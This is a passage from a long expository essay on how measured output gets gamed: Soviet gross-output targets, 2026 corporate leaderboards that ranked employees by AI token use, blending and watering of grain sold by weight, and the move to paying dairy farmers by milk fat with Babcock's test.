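Gross output also depends on how production is divided among enterprises. Suppose the yarn in a coat is worth 10 roubles, the woven cloth 25 and the finished coat 50. A spinning mill, a weaving mill and a tailoring factory together report 85 roubles of gross output. If one enterprise carries out all three stages and counts only what leaves its gates, it reports 50. Splitting that enterprise into three raises reported output by 70%, although the number of coats stays the same.

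Managers could use unfinished goods to meet a target with very little to sell. Kushnirsky, who worked for almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan before leaving the country, explains the method in *Soviet Planning*. Managers understated their stock of unfinished goods when planners drew up the plan and overstated it when reporting results. If a factory finishes goods worth 900,000 roubles while its stock of unfinished goods grows from 100,000 to 110,000, its gross output is 910,000. If the manager reports the opening stock as 80,000 and the closing stock as 130,000, the reported output rises to 950,000.

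### The 1965 reform

In a resolution of 4 October 1965, the party and government criticised plan targets because they "orient enterprises toward the achievement of quantitative results", and said enterprises were not held accountable enough for poor quality. The 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales revenue as the main value target and gave profit a larger role in bonuses. Khrushchev had already raised the idea of judging individual enterprises by profit in 1962, though he insisted that Soviet industry as a whole existed to satisfy society's needs.

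Sales revenue counted only goods that buyers had accepted, so half-made machines no longer helped managers meet the target. But in a shortage, buyers accept goods they would rather not have. The price of a coat also still included the cost of the cloth, so a manager could raise sales revenue by using expensive materials, as before.

Profit would discourage waste if buyers could go elsewhere, but Soviet officials set most prices by adding a margin to cost. At a margin of 10%, a coat that costs 50 roubles to make earns a profit of 5 roubles, and one that costs 100 earns 10. A manager who cut the cost of an existing product could keep the difference until officials revised the price, but he still had a reason to prefer the expensive product when choosing what to make. Enterprises still received targets in physical units for their most important products.

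In *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, the economist Nikolai Fedorenko (1967) expected the reform to make production more efficient. Kushnirsky, writing in 1981, considered it clear that the reform had failed to achieve its goals. In 1979, the government had tried again with a measure called normative net output, which left out materials and credited each product with a standard allowance for wages and profit. Using expensive cloth no longer raised measured output, but making products with a generous labour allowance did.

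### The quality mark

The state quality mark, a pentagon stamped on products or their packaging from 1967, was meant to reward quality directly. A commission compared a product with official standards and the best foreign equivalents. If the product passed, the factory could use the mark for a few years and usually charge more. The higher price made output in roubles a rough quality-weighted total, since a radio with the mark counted for more than one without it.

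The higher price for certified models gave managers a reason to improve their products, but also to concentrate on passing the examination. Because the commission certified a model rather than each radio sold, a factory that prepared its samples carefully and then returned to ordinary production would collect the higher price on every radio it sold until the certificate ran out.

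## Tokens consumed as a measure of employees' use of AI

In 2026, dashboards and rankings at several American technology companies credited engineers for the number of tokens they used with AI models. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. Using as many tokens as possible to look productive became known as tokenmaxxing. A Soviet tailoring factory had a similar problem, because its gross output target credited it for the cost of its cloth and the manager therefore wanted expensive cloth.

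### What the total adds up

OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters long and that a request of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Many companies that sell access to models charge by the token, both for what the model reads and for what it writes, so an employer can get each employee's usage from the billing records. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that companies use this figure to monitor the adoption of AI, set budgets and measure productivity. They point out that the employer usually sees only the total and not what the employee was doing.

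Tokens come in whole units, but the total behaves like a mass or volume. The model's software divides text into tokens, so an employee can't raise the total by splitting them, just as the diamond maximiser can't gain by splitting a carbon atom. Employees raised their totals by running more text through the models, much of it worth little or nothing.

An employee's token total depends on how they divide up the work. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a programming job in many steps, resends the conversation to the model at each step. If you put ten questions about a 20,000-token document in one message, the model reads about 20,000 tokens. If you ask them one at a time in the same conversation, it reads the document ten times, or about 200,000 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues studied engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and found that the median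 call to a model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Leaving an agent running therefore raises the total a great deal, while a model's tendency to write longer answers adds little.

### The Meta leaderboard

In April 2026 the technology news site The Information revealed that Meta had an internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's AI model Claude. An employee had built it independently, using company data. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens over 30 days, and the top user reportedly used 281 billion.

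A total of 281 billion tokens in 30 days averages about 108,000 tokens a second and is about 400 times the average for everyone on the leaderboard. No one could read or type that much, but many agents working at once and rereading the same files might use that many tokens on real work, so the total alone doesn't prove that the user was padding.

Munis calculated that, at $5 per million tokens, the top user's tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million and the company's total would have cost about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, part of a newsletter for software engineers, estimated the total at $900 million at list prices, but thought a discount could bring it down to somewhere above $100 million. These are estimates, not what Meta paid. Providers also charge less for text they have stored from an earlier step, which can make up much of what an agent reads.

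Some employees left agents running for hours to pad their numbers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which relays The Information's reporting. Anonymous engineers at Meta similarly told Gergely that many colleagues ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and that the people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. Anyone at the company could apparently check this by reading the stored prompts. The engineers could see the waste, but they didn't estimate how many people were responsible for it.

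The leaderboard went offline two days after the story appeared. Its closing notice gave data "being shared externally" as the reason and didn't mention waste. Meta told *Fortune* that the employee had chosen to take the dashboard down and that the company had not asked for this. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media, and suggests that the company may have realised how much waste it caused. Meta's statement is more direct evidence of who made the decision, since Gergely doesn't quote anyone at the company on this, but Meta had an obvious interest in how the story looked. The Information also reported that Meta had a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers.

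One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted engineers to use AI heavily because records of their work with it could help train its next coding model. If so, some of the padding was useful to Meta. But this guess fits poorly with the fact that an employee built the leaderboard independently.

### Trivial tasks at Amazon

On 12 May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use (summarised for *Fortune* in Roytburg 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Several unnamed employees told the newspaper they worried that managers were watching the figures anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

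Amazon restricted who could see usage statistics for whole teams, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*, and shut the leaderboard down in May. The shutdown came after Amazon found that employees were gaming the leaderboard, according to a CNBC report relayed in Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. The Amazon case is somewhat better supported than the Meta one because it doesn't rest only on unnamed employees. HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against tokenmaxxing as companies grapple with growing AI costs* quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," and asking them to use it to solve problems for customers and the business.

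### Padding to reach a minimum

A ranking gives people no stopping point, because a colleague can always overtake them. Salesforce, a business software company, set a minimum instead. An engineer there told Gergely about a desktop tool that showed each person's spending next to the expected minimum, then $100 a month on one coding tool and $70 on another. Some engineers met the minimum by asking the tools to build products that were unrelated to their jobs and that they would never release.

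Like the Soviet managers who stopped once they had met the plan, these engineers had little reason to go far beyond the target. But Salesforce also let them look up each other's spending, and many aimed for slightly above average. If everyone does that, the average rises and they all have to spend more the next month to stay above it.

A Microsoft engineer who was worried about job security described to Gergely three ways to inflate token use. The engineer asked an AI tool questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes only to throw them away, and gave it jobs that would have been quicker to do by hand. The prototypes are plainly filler. The questions are harder to classify because the engineer did get answers, though about ten times more slowly than by reading the documentation.

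### The case for ranking people by usage

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, found Amazon's situation unhealthy but told *Fortune* that most people won't try something new without an incentive. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) sets out the argument in more detail for DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform. About 30% of the developers in a DORA survey trusted AI output "a little" or "not at all". A ranking gives such people a fairly harmless reason to experiment, and a company can't benefit from tools that nobody tries. The ranking also shows who the heaviest users are, who may have methods worth teaching. Conaway still concludes that the harms outweigh the benefits, partly because of reports that some developers kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead.

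The best example in favour of measuring token use is Shopify, an e-commerce company that built a token leaderboard in 2025. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asked the top spenders what they were doing with the tokens, so anyone padding their usage risked having to explain it. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and added a "circuit breaker" that cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day. Gergely thinks the ranking worked well because it pushed developers to try AI tools when they were much weaker than they are now. However, he relies largely on Thawar's account and doesn't compare Shopify with a similar company that had no ranking.

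Amazon also provides some support. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as token use "deeply flawed" but says they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He attributes this partly to rising productivity on the teams that have embraced AI the most. Such a correlation could also appear if the most productive teams were keener on new tools. Even if AI did make those teams more productive, rewarding everyone else for using tokens might not have the same effect.

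Output also seems to rise much more slowly than token use. The heaviest users consumed about 10 times the average number of tokens and produced twice the output, according to data from Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, cited in TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*.

### How much of the total was padding

Nobody has published a figure for how much of the token use at Meta, Amazon or any other company is padding rather than useful work. Agarwal and colleagues describe the reports of inflated usage as anecdotal, and their study shows why padding can't be measured from a token count.

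Researchers followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks from 29 June 2026 and compared each engineer's token use with their commits, the changes they saved to the company's code. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th percentile.

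JetBrains had no usage target, so its engineers had much less reason to pad than those at Amazon or Salesforce. Their token totals still varied enormously for the same visible output. If one engineer used 50 times as many tokens as another for the same number of commits, a manager would have little basis for accusing anyone of padding.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that up to about two fifths of the tokens did not vary with the week's commits. These include tokens spent on research, planning and abandoned experiments, as well as those that any use of an agent requires, so the figure doesn't measure waste. Heavy-use weeks with no commits accounted for only 3% of tokens. In 89% of the evaluations of coding agents in a separate company survey, technical staff said they had used the agent in the past week for something other than writing code.

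A company could learn more by reading a sample of prompts, much as an assay tests a sample of ore. This might expose an agent left running on meaningless tasks, but a prototype that an engineer always meant to throw away looks much like one that failed.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether the extra tokens improve results. One language model played an employee supervising another model that did the work. The researchers told the "employee" either to keep asking for more work or to get a correct result cheaply. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the second instruction cut average use from 21,100 tokens per task to 9,400, while the success rate barely changed, from 48.8% to 48.2%. On the hardest repairs, however, success fell from 39.8% to 25%. On average, more than half the tokens were close to filler, but some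 of them contributed to correct repairs of difficult problems. Because the researchers prescribed both kinds of behaviour, the simulation can't show whether a ranking would lead real employees to waste tokens.

### What replaced the rankings

By the summer, several companies were limiting employees' AI use instead of encouraging it. Uber had spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, and in June it capped each employee at $1,500 a month, according to Rogelberg (2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Constantin (2026, *Tokenminimizing*) reported that Meta and AT&T were also capping use. In August, Microsoft reportedly told engineers to focus on results for customers and the business, not on token use (Business Standard, *Beyond tokenmaxxing*).

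A cap limits the cost of padding, but an allowance can become a target. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he could imagine giving every engineer tokens worth about half their base pay. Days later he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

Other replacements measure what employees produce. Salesforce introduced "agentic work units", which are meant to record completed work. Amazon adopted "normalized deployments", a measure of code that ships, according to the Miami Herald. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, told CNBC that the business looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live software. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing doesn't raise any of these measures. But if the measures count items, they bring back the incentive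 to split work, because an engineer can raise the count by releasing one change as three smaller ones. "Normalized" may mean that Amazon corrects for this.

Amazon has not given up token counts altogether. Its memo, published on 27 October, allows managers and engineers to use such measures "with care and judgement", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. The memo also tells engineers that if their work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing". Yet Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that the memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools. A team near the bottom therefore still has a reason to run some unnecessary tasks, though only enough to get out of the lowest tenth.

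## Grain sold by weight: foreign material, water and blending to the limit

Grain buyers pay by weight, but they test a sample before settling the bill. Harvested grain comes with chaff, weed seeds, broken kernels and water, all of which add to its weight. American buyers deduct some of this material from the weight they pay for. For some of the rest they only set a maximum, so a seller whose grain is below the maximum can gain by bringing it closer to the limit.

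### How a load of wheat becomes a payment

Farmers usually sell to a grain elevator, a business that stores grain in tall bins and loads it onto trains, barges or ships. The elevator weighs the load and samples it in several places with a probe. A screening device then removes the dockage, which is mostly chaff, dust and other material that isn't wheat.

Farm Progress' *Wheat price may be tempered by discounts* gives the example of a 60,000-pound load with 1.5% dockage. The elevator subtracts 900 pounds and credits the farmer with 59,100, or 985 bushels of 60 pounds each. It also lowers the price, because flour mills and foreign buyers insist on less than 1% dockage and the wheat will need cleaning. At a discount of 6 cents a bushel, the figure in one elevator's schedule, the farmer loses $59.10 in addition to the price of 15 bushels.

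Recent schedules also deduct dockage by weight. Under Sunrise Cooperative's *Wheat Discount Schedule* (2025), 0.6% dockage reduces the weight the farmer is paid for by 0.6%, and Cargill (2026) deducts dockage above 0.1%. Sunrise also sets a base moisture of 13.5%. For wetter grain, buyers commonly charge for drying or reduce the weight they pay for.

### Deducting foreign material or limiting it

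The official US standards treat wheat and corn differently. The *United States Standards for Wheat*, in the government's online federal regulations (eCFR), set no limit on dockage in any grade, and inspectors remove it before grading. The standards do limit foreign material, which is the non-wheat material left after screening. The limits range from 0.4% for U.S. No. 1 wheat to 5% for U.S. No. 5.

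Corn has no separate dockage. The eCFR's *United States Standards for Corn* set a combined limit for broken corn and foreign material: 2% for No. 1, 3% for No. 2, and 4%, 5% and 7% for the lower grades. Much of this material can be corn, because the category covers everything that falls through a sieve with holes about 4.8 millimetres wide, plus anything other than corn that stays on top.

A buyer who orders No. 2 corn at a flat price per tonne pays the same whether it contains 2.1% or 3% broken corn and foreign material. The parties could instead agree to deduct that material from the weight.

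Suppose a seller has 100 tonnes of perfectly clean corn and adds x tonnes of this material. The mixture stays within the limit for No. 2 as long as

x/(100 + x) ≤ 0.03

which allows x to be at most 3/0.97, or about 3.1 tonnes. The seller can deliver 103.1 tonnes and collect the corn price for all of it. At $200 a tonne, the addition brings in about $619. If the buyer deducted the material instead, he would pay for 97% of 103.1 tonnes, which is 100 tonnes, and the seller would have bought and shipped the filler for nothing.

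Blending up to a limit L turns C tonnes of clean grain into C/(1 − L) tonnes. The gain can't exceed about 3% for No. 2 corn or 7.5% for No. 5, whereas the optimiser in the earlier arithmetic kept buying filler until its budget ran out. A limit therefore protects the buyer, but it gives the seller no credit for grain cleaner than the grade requires.

The seller couldn't lawfully use chaff for this. Federal rules on grain handling, which FindLaw reproduces, generally forbid adding dockage or foreign material to grain, but they let a seller add clean broken corn to whole corn or mix clean corn with dirtier corn. So the extra 3.1 tonnes would have to be broken kernels, or the seller would have to reach 3% by mixing in a dirtier lot.

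### How close exported corn comes to the limit

Exported corn ends up close to the No. 2 limit. The U.S. Grains Council's *2024/2025 Corn Export Cargo Quality Report* (2025) found that broken corn and foreign material rose from an average of 0.6% at harvest to 2.5% at export. For the following crop, the average rose from 0.3% to 2.4%, the lowest export figure in the survey's 15 years, according to AgriNews' *U.S. corn quality remains high through supply chain* (2026).

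This increase looks like blending to the limit. The Council, which promotes American grain exports, attributes it to breakage, because kernels crack each time somebody moves them. The regional figures fit that explanation. Corn sent to Mexico by rail from inland terminals had probably passed through fewer elevators, and it averaged 1.7%, compared with 2.7% at the Gulf ports and 2.8% in the Pacific Northwest. But an elevator that returned broken kernels to the grain would also raise the average, so these figures can't show how much blending there was. A seller under contract for No. 2 corn also has little reason to screen out the fragments once the corn is at 2.5%.

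### Dockage that nobody deducts

Deducting dockage from the weight works only if the buyer knows how much there is. In the 1980s, some elevators removed dust and dockage from export grain and then added it back as they loaded the ship, according to Congress's auditors in *General Accounting Office's Review of Concerns About Quality in U.S. Grain Exports* (1986). A rounding rule let inspectors leave a certain percentage of dockage unreported, so the seller was paid the price of wheat for that portion.

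Inspectors now report wheat dockage to the nearest tenth of a percent, but according to the eCFR, they still disregard fractions of a percent in sorghum and flaxseed. They would report no dockage in a 50,000-tonne cargo of sorghum that contained 450 tonnes of it (0.9%).

Errors in the test have the same effect. Country elevators in Oklahoma tended to underestimate dockage in the 1995 and 1996 harvests, according to earlier research summarised in Elliot, Adam and Kenkel's *Can the Grain Marketing System Provide Sufficient Quality Incentives to Producers?* The elevators paid too much for poor wheat and too little for good wheat. Farmers with poor wheat benefited without having to cheat, and a farmer who knew about the error had less reason to deliver clean grain.

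### Water as a dust suppressant

Water is harder to police than chaff because every kernel already contains some. In the early 1990s a few elevators were spraying water on grain, saying it kept down the dust, which can explode violently enough to shatter concrete bins. Other merchants complained that the real purpose was to add weight.

The US Department of Agriculture's Federal Grain Inspection Service banned adding water to grain. In *Prohibition on Adding Water to Grain* (1994), it calculated that spraying 0.3% water by weight onto a 50,000-tonne shipload of wheat would add 150 tonnes. At $128 a tonne, and ignoring evaporation, the shipper would earn over $19,000 from the added water.

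The Service also compared water with other dust suppressants. On a shipload of soybeans worth $7.2 million, $76 of water added weight worth $21,600. Soybean oil needed a much smaller dose, but cost $3,364 and added weight worth only $1,440. An elevator manager who wanted only to control dust, and chose between the two by cost, would therefore have picked water.

More than 100 of the 341 people and organisations that commented on the proposed ban opposed it at least partly for safety reasons. A safety director at ConAgra's grain processing business wrote that he had seen a dramatic difference in dust levels where elevators used suppressant fluids. Ronald Noyes, an agricultural engineer at Oklahoma State University, argued that adding 500 parts per million of water was justifiable for dust control. That is 0.05%, a sixth of the dose in the Service's example, and part of it would evaporate.

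But very few elevators seemed to need water to control dust. All 63 active export elevators could collect dust with air systems, and only three, all run by one company, applied water directly to grain. The Department's acting Inspector General wrote that, according to his investigators, most elevators using water did so more to increase weight than to suppress dust. Some were adding it at points where it made little sense for dust control.

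Seventy-seven commenters wanted the Service to regulate water instead of banning it. The Food and Drug Administration already considered adding water for weight to be adulteration, but accepted that small amounts might be necessary for safety. Officials had struggled to prove intent or define a small amount. No test of the grain could distinguish added water from natural moisture, so an inspector would have had to monitor the spraying. The Service estimated that permits could soon cost it more than $1.5 million a year. It also feared that legal spraying would spread, because elevators that didn't spray would have to compete with ones that did. One grain company executive warned that water might be added half a dozen times or more between the farm and the final user.

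In the late 1990s ConAgra pleaded guilty to charges over conduct at its grain-buying division, Peavey, according to The Western Producer's *ConAgra pays millions in grain tampering fines*. The charges covered 12 of Peavey's 76 facilities between 1988 and 1992. The company had added water to soybeans to increase their weight, though it at first said the water was for dust. It had also given gratuities to licensed samplers, who then let employees replace poor samples with better ones. Peavey supported a permit system with "tamper-proof" computer controls. Corporate Research Project's *ConAgra* reports a settlement of $8.3 million, including a $4.4 million criminal fine.

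The ban took effect on 11 February 1995. It applies to everyone who handles grain and forbids adding water "for purposes other than milling, malting, or similar processing operations". Washing wheat to remove smut, a fungal disease, counts as processing. The Service said the ban didn't affect water-based insecticides.

### Paying for dry matter

Eleven commenters suggested changing what buyers pay for. Lowell Hill, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois, argued that pricing grain by its dry matter would remove the economic incentive to add water.

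Suppose a buyer pays the full price per tonne for any wheat with up to 13.5% moisture. A seller has 100 tonnes at 12% moisture, which contain 88 tonnes of dry matter. By adding 1.7 tonnes of water, the seller raises the moisture to 13.5% and is paid for 101.7 tonnes. If the buyer paid for dry matter instead, the seller would be paid for 88 tonnes with or without the added water.

Under dry-matter pricing, the buyer would need to know only how much water the grain contained, not where it came from, which avoids the problem that made permits unworkable. The method still depends on honest sampling, and Peavey's employees had found a way around sampling. Spraying can also soak some kernels and leave others dry, which makes a representative sample harder to take. The Service favoured this way of removing the incentive to add water but had no authority to make buyers and sellers adopt it.

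### Why the shape of a discount schedule matters

An elevator can also earn more from the grain it already has by cleaning it or by commingling it, which means mixing lots together. Hennessy and Wahl (1997) modelled this choice in *Discount Schedules and Grower Incentives in Grain Marketing*. The better option depends on how the buyer's discount grows with the amount of dockage. A discount schedule is convex if each further point of dockage costs the seller more than the one before, and concave if it costs less.

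Mixing 1,000 bushels of clean grain with 1,000 bushels at 4% dockage gives 2,000 bushels at 2%. The following table compares three schedules that charge the same as each other at 0% and at 4%. For simplicity, the buyer deducts nothing from the weight.

| Schedule | Discount per bushel at 0%, 2% and 4% | Total discount if sold separately | Total discount if mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0, 2 and 8 cents | $80 | $40 |
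| Straight line | 0, 4 and 8 cents | $80 | $80 |
| Concave | 0, 6 and 8 cents | $80 | $120 |

Mixing saves the seller $40 under the convex schedule and costs the seller $40 under the concave one, although the dockage is the same in every case. Only the linear schedule gives the seller no reason to rearrange the dockage.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. If D(q) is the discount at dockage level q and D is convex, then for two equal lots

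D((q₁ + q₂)/2) ≤ (D(q₁) + D(q₂))/2

The left side is the discount per bushel on the mixture, and the right side is the average discount on the separate lots. For a concave D the inequality points the other way. (Some papers describe the price instead of the discount. Since the price falls as the discount rises, a convex discount schedule is a concave price schedule.)

A concave schedule encourages cleaning because the first traces of dockage are the most expensive, so the seller gains by concentrating the dockage in as little grain as possible. Miao and Hennessy (2011), in *Economic Value of Information*, point out that an elevator can separate dockage from grain completely. For example, it can divide 1,000 bushels containing 1% dockage into 990 clean bushels and 10 bushels of cleanings. It can't do the same with protein, which is inside the kernels. Sorting a load made up of wheat with 10%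 protein and wheat with 14% can't produce a bushel outside that range.

Each grade sets a maximum share of foreign material, and the discount jumps at that limit, so it is neither convex nor concave throughout. Under a 3% limit, an elevator with 100 tonnes of corn at 2% can mix in 50 tonnes at 5% to get 150 tonnes at exactly 3%. One more tonne of the dirtier corn would put the entire mixture over the limit. The elevator therefore does best to blend to just below the limit, leaving a small margin for error in the test.

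### Whether rearranging the grain pays

Hennessy and Wahl also studied records from wheat elevators to see whether the discounts would cover the cost of cleaning and commingling. Rearranging the grain appeared to be marginally profitable at some dockage levels. This is much weaker evidence of temptation than the figures for water, where spending $76 returned $21,600. They also noted that a separate market for cleanings could change the best arrangement. If livestock owners will buy the cleanings as feed, for instance, cleaning may be profitable even under a discount schedule that would otherwise favour mixing.

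The simple rule can also reverse. *The Economics of Purifying and Blending* (Hennessy, 1996), a theoretical paper published a year earlier, found that the slope of the price schedule matters as well as its curvature. A processor may do best to purify material where the curvature favours blending, or the reverse.

Processing costs are one reason this can happen, as the table's figures show. Under the concave schedule, keeping the two lots apart saves $40, but the elevator should still mix them if separate storage costs $60. Under the convex schedule, an elevator that has the 4% lot but no clean grain to mix with it could cut the discount from 8 cents to 2 by cleaning the lot to 2%. If cleaning costs 3 cents a bushel, it is worth doing even though the schedule rewards mixing.

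### When blending becomes adulteration

Blending makes use of grain that would be hard to sell alone. Suppose an elevator has 300 tonnes of corn with 5% broken corn and foreign material, which can grade no higher than No. 4, and 700 tonnes with 1%. Together they make 1,000 tonnes at 2.2%, within the limit for No. 2. The buyer gets the grade he ordered, the farmer with the poorer corn can sell it, and the elevator has added nothing to the total.

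Mixing also makes grain more uniform, which helps processors. The U.S. Grains Council measured this for test weight, the weight of a given volume of grain and a rough guide to its quality. The standard deviation fell from 1.27 pounds per bushel at the 2024 harvest to 0.62 at export.

However, blending hurts buyers who had been receiving the cleaner lots. A mill that used to get corn at 1% under a contract for No. 2 has less sound corn to process when it starts to get 2.2%, but it has no claim. In 1986 GAO described wheat blending as both downgrading clean wheat and upgrading dirty wheat. Foreign buyers were complaining about quality at the time, and GAO called for research into whether some kinds of blending needed restrictions.

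US law lets elevators blend grain with more of the same kind, but not with other material. They may mix wheat with wheat to adjust quality, and may put broken kernels back as long as nobody has added dockage or foreign material to them. Under the federal food law, a food is adulterated if someone has added any substance "so as to increase its bulk or weight", which includes dust, chaff or water that an elevator adds for weight. Following the grain-handling rules doesn't excuse a seller from the food law.

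Legality therefore depends on how the material got into the grain. Two cargoes of corn that each contain 2.5% broken corn and foreign material can receive the same grade, even if one reached that level through ordinary handling and the other because an elevator swept dust back into it. A limit on composition can't distinguish between them, so the regulations also prohibit particular handling practices.

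The prohibition has had exceptions. From May to December 1987, export elevators loading a ship could return dockage and foreign material, but not dust, to the grain, and only to make the cargo uniform. Officials can still exempt grain that goes directly to a domestic processor, who must use it and not resell it as grain. Elevators can also sell the dockage they remove if they market it separately.

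## Milk paid by volume, then by fat and protein

Lowell Hill's proposal to price grain by its dry matter had a precedent in the dairy trade. In the 1890s, American creameries and cheese factories began paying farmers for the fat in their milk instead of for the milk as a whole. Milk is more than four fifths water, so a farmer could add a little extra water without anyone noticing.

### Watering, skimming and inches of cream

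Under the older system, a cheese factory mixed all the milk it received and shared the proceeds according to the weight each farmer had brought. Farrington and Woll (1918), in *Testing Milk and Its Products*, a manual for dairy students, say that this tempted some farmers to water or skim their milk. Suppose a farmer has 100 kg of milk containing 4 kg of fat. If he skims off 2 kg of fat and adds 2 kg of water, the factory still pays him for 100 kg, and he can make butter from the fat he kept.

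Creameries had a similar problem. Until about 1890 most of them bought cream that farmers had skimmed at home, and paid for it by the inch of depth. An inch was supposed to make a pound of butter, but the yield varied greatly from farm to farm and from one delivery to the next. A farmer who let more milk come away with the cream could sell more inches.

Even honest farmers had a reason to produce thin milk. Schoenman, who taught milk testing at the University of Wisconsin and had made cheese for many years, wrote in his 1894 booklet *Milk testing* that "weight is money." In his weekly tests, the richest milk averaged one percentage point more fat than the thinnest. He estimated that a farmer who delivered 85,000 pounds of the richest milk in a season gave away $102 worth of fat to bring his neighbour's milk up to the average.

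Paying by volume could drive away the best suppliers. According to American Heritage's *1890 One Hundred Years Ago*, a university dean complained that honest men had stopped taking their milk to the creameries.

Inspectors could look for water with a lactometer, a float that sits higher in denser milk. Water makes milk less dense, but taking off cream makes it denser, so a farmer who did both in the right proportions could leave the reading unchanged. Schoenman's method combined the lactometer reading L with the percentage of fat F to estimate the percentage of other solids:

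(L + 0.7F)/3.8

Milk with a reading of 26 and 3% fat has about 7.4% other solids. Schoenman took 8.5% as the minimum for undiluted milk, which implies that this sample was 13% added water. Average milk contains about 9%, but he chose the lower figure to avoid accusing farmers whose cows gave naturally thin milk. Like the limits on grain, this allowed some dilution, since a farmer with average milk could add nearly 6% of its weight in water before it fell below the standard.

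### Babcock's fat test

To pay for fat, a creamery had to measure it in every farmer's milk. Some had tried churning a small sample from each farmer, but this took too much labour. F. G. Short published a chemical test in Wisconsin in 1888, but it was slow and rather difficult for anyone but a chemist. In July 1890 Stephen Babcock, chief chemist at the state's agricultural experiment station, published a simpler one.

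The operator measures 17.6 millilitres of milk, about 18 grams, into a bottle with a narrow, graduated neck and adds about the same volume of sulphuric acid. The acid dissolves everything except the fat. A machine spins the bottle for about five minutes to separate the fat, which is lighter than the rest. The operator then adds hot water to raise the fat into the neck, spins the bottle for another minute and reads the percentage of fat from the scale. Schoenman thought an average schoolboy of fourteen could test the milk of a dozen cows in ten to fifteen minutes.

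If a farmer delivers M kilograms of milk in which fat makes up a share f, and the creamery pays p per kilogram of fat, he earns p × f × M. Adding w kilograms of water raises the weight to M + w but lowers the share of fat to fM/(M + w). The milk still contains fM kilograms of fat, so he earns no more and has to haul the water. If he skims the milk, he now loses p for each kilogram of fat he removes.

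In Schoenman's example, three farmers share $127.36 from a month's butter. The next table compares his split of the money by fat with a split by weight.

| Farmer | Milk (pounds) | Fat (pounds) | Share by weight | Share by fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,230 | 258.51 | $72.22 | $63.16 |
| B | 3,564 | 145.38 | $31.27 | $35.53 |
| C | 2,720 | 117.32 | $23.87 | $28.67 |

If farmer A added 1,000 pounds of water and the total payment stayed at $127.36, his share by weight would rise to $75.77, and B and C would receive less. His share by fat would stay at $63.16.

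The result also depends on the sample. Cream rises, so milk from the top of a can is richer than milk from the bottom, and the operator has to mix the milk without churning it. To avoid testing every delivery separately, factories put a little of each farmer's milk in a jar with a preservative and tested the jar once a week. In 114 trials at the Wisconsin Dairy School, these composite samples averaged 3.654% fat, compared with 3.676% for the separate samples. The two results differed by more than 0.2 percentage points in only four trials, all with partly churned milk.

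The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *331 CMR 7.00* (2016) requires a representative sample of each farmer's entire delivery. When a tank truck collects the milk, someone has to take the sample at the farm, before the milk mixes with anyone else's.

### What the fat test changed

Babcock and the university chose not to patent the test, and by 1893 demand had exhausted the print runs of the bulletins and annual report describing it, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Free As Well Water*. In 1918, Farrington and Woll wrote that American dairies that paid by quality had used the test almost exclusively for 25 years.

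The evidence that farmers changed what they delivered is much weaker. The Wisconsin Historical Society credits the test with helping to discourage watering and skimming, but gives no figures for either practice before or after 1890. The widespread use of the test shows that dairies found it useful, but it may have reduced cheating or only let them divide the money more fairly among farmers who kept delivering the same milk as before.

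Payment by fat changed which cows were worth keeping. In a parable by Schoenman, Farmer Jones is proud of Bess, who gives 32 pounds of milk a day, and plans to sell Daisy, who gives 22. The test finds 2.8% fat in Bess's milk and 4.6% in Daisy's, so Daisy produces 1.01 pounds of fat a day and Bess 0.90. Real cows could differ even more, and among six at the university's experimental farm, the three with the richest milk averaged 6.76% fat and the other three 3.16%. These figures show how much a farmer could gain by testing his herd, but not how many farmers did so or what they bred afterwards.

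### Cheese, protein and the fat-plus-two formula

Cheese also contains casein, the main protein in milk. According to Farrington and Woll, the yield of cheese rises nearly in proportion to the fat in the milk. They considered fat a fair basis for payment because richer milk also makes better cheese. But a factory that pays only for fat gives farmers no credit for the protein.

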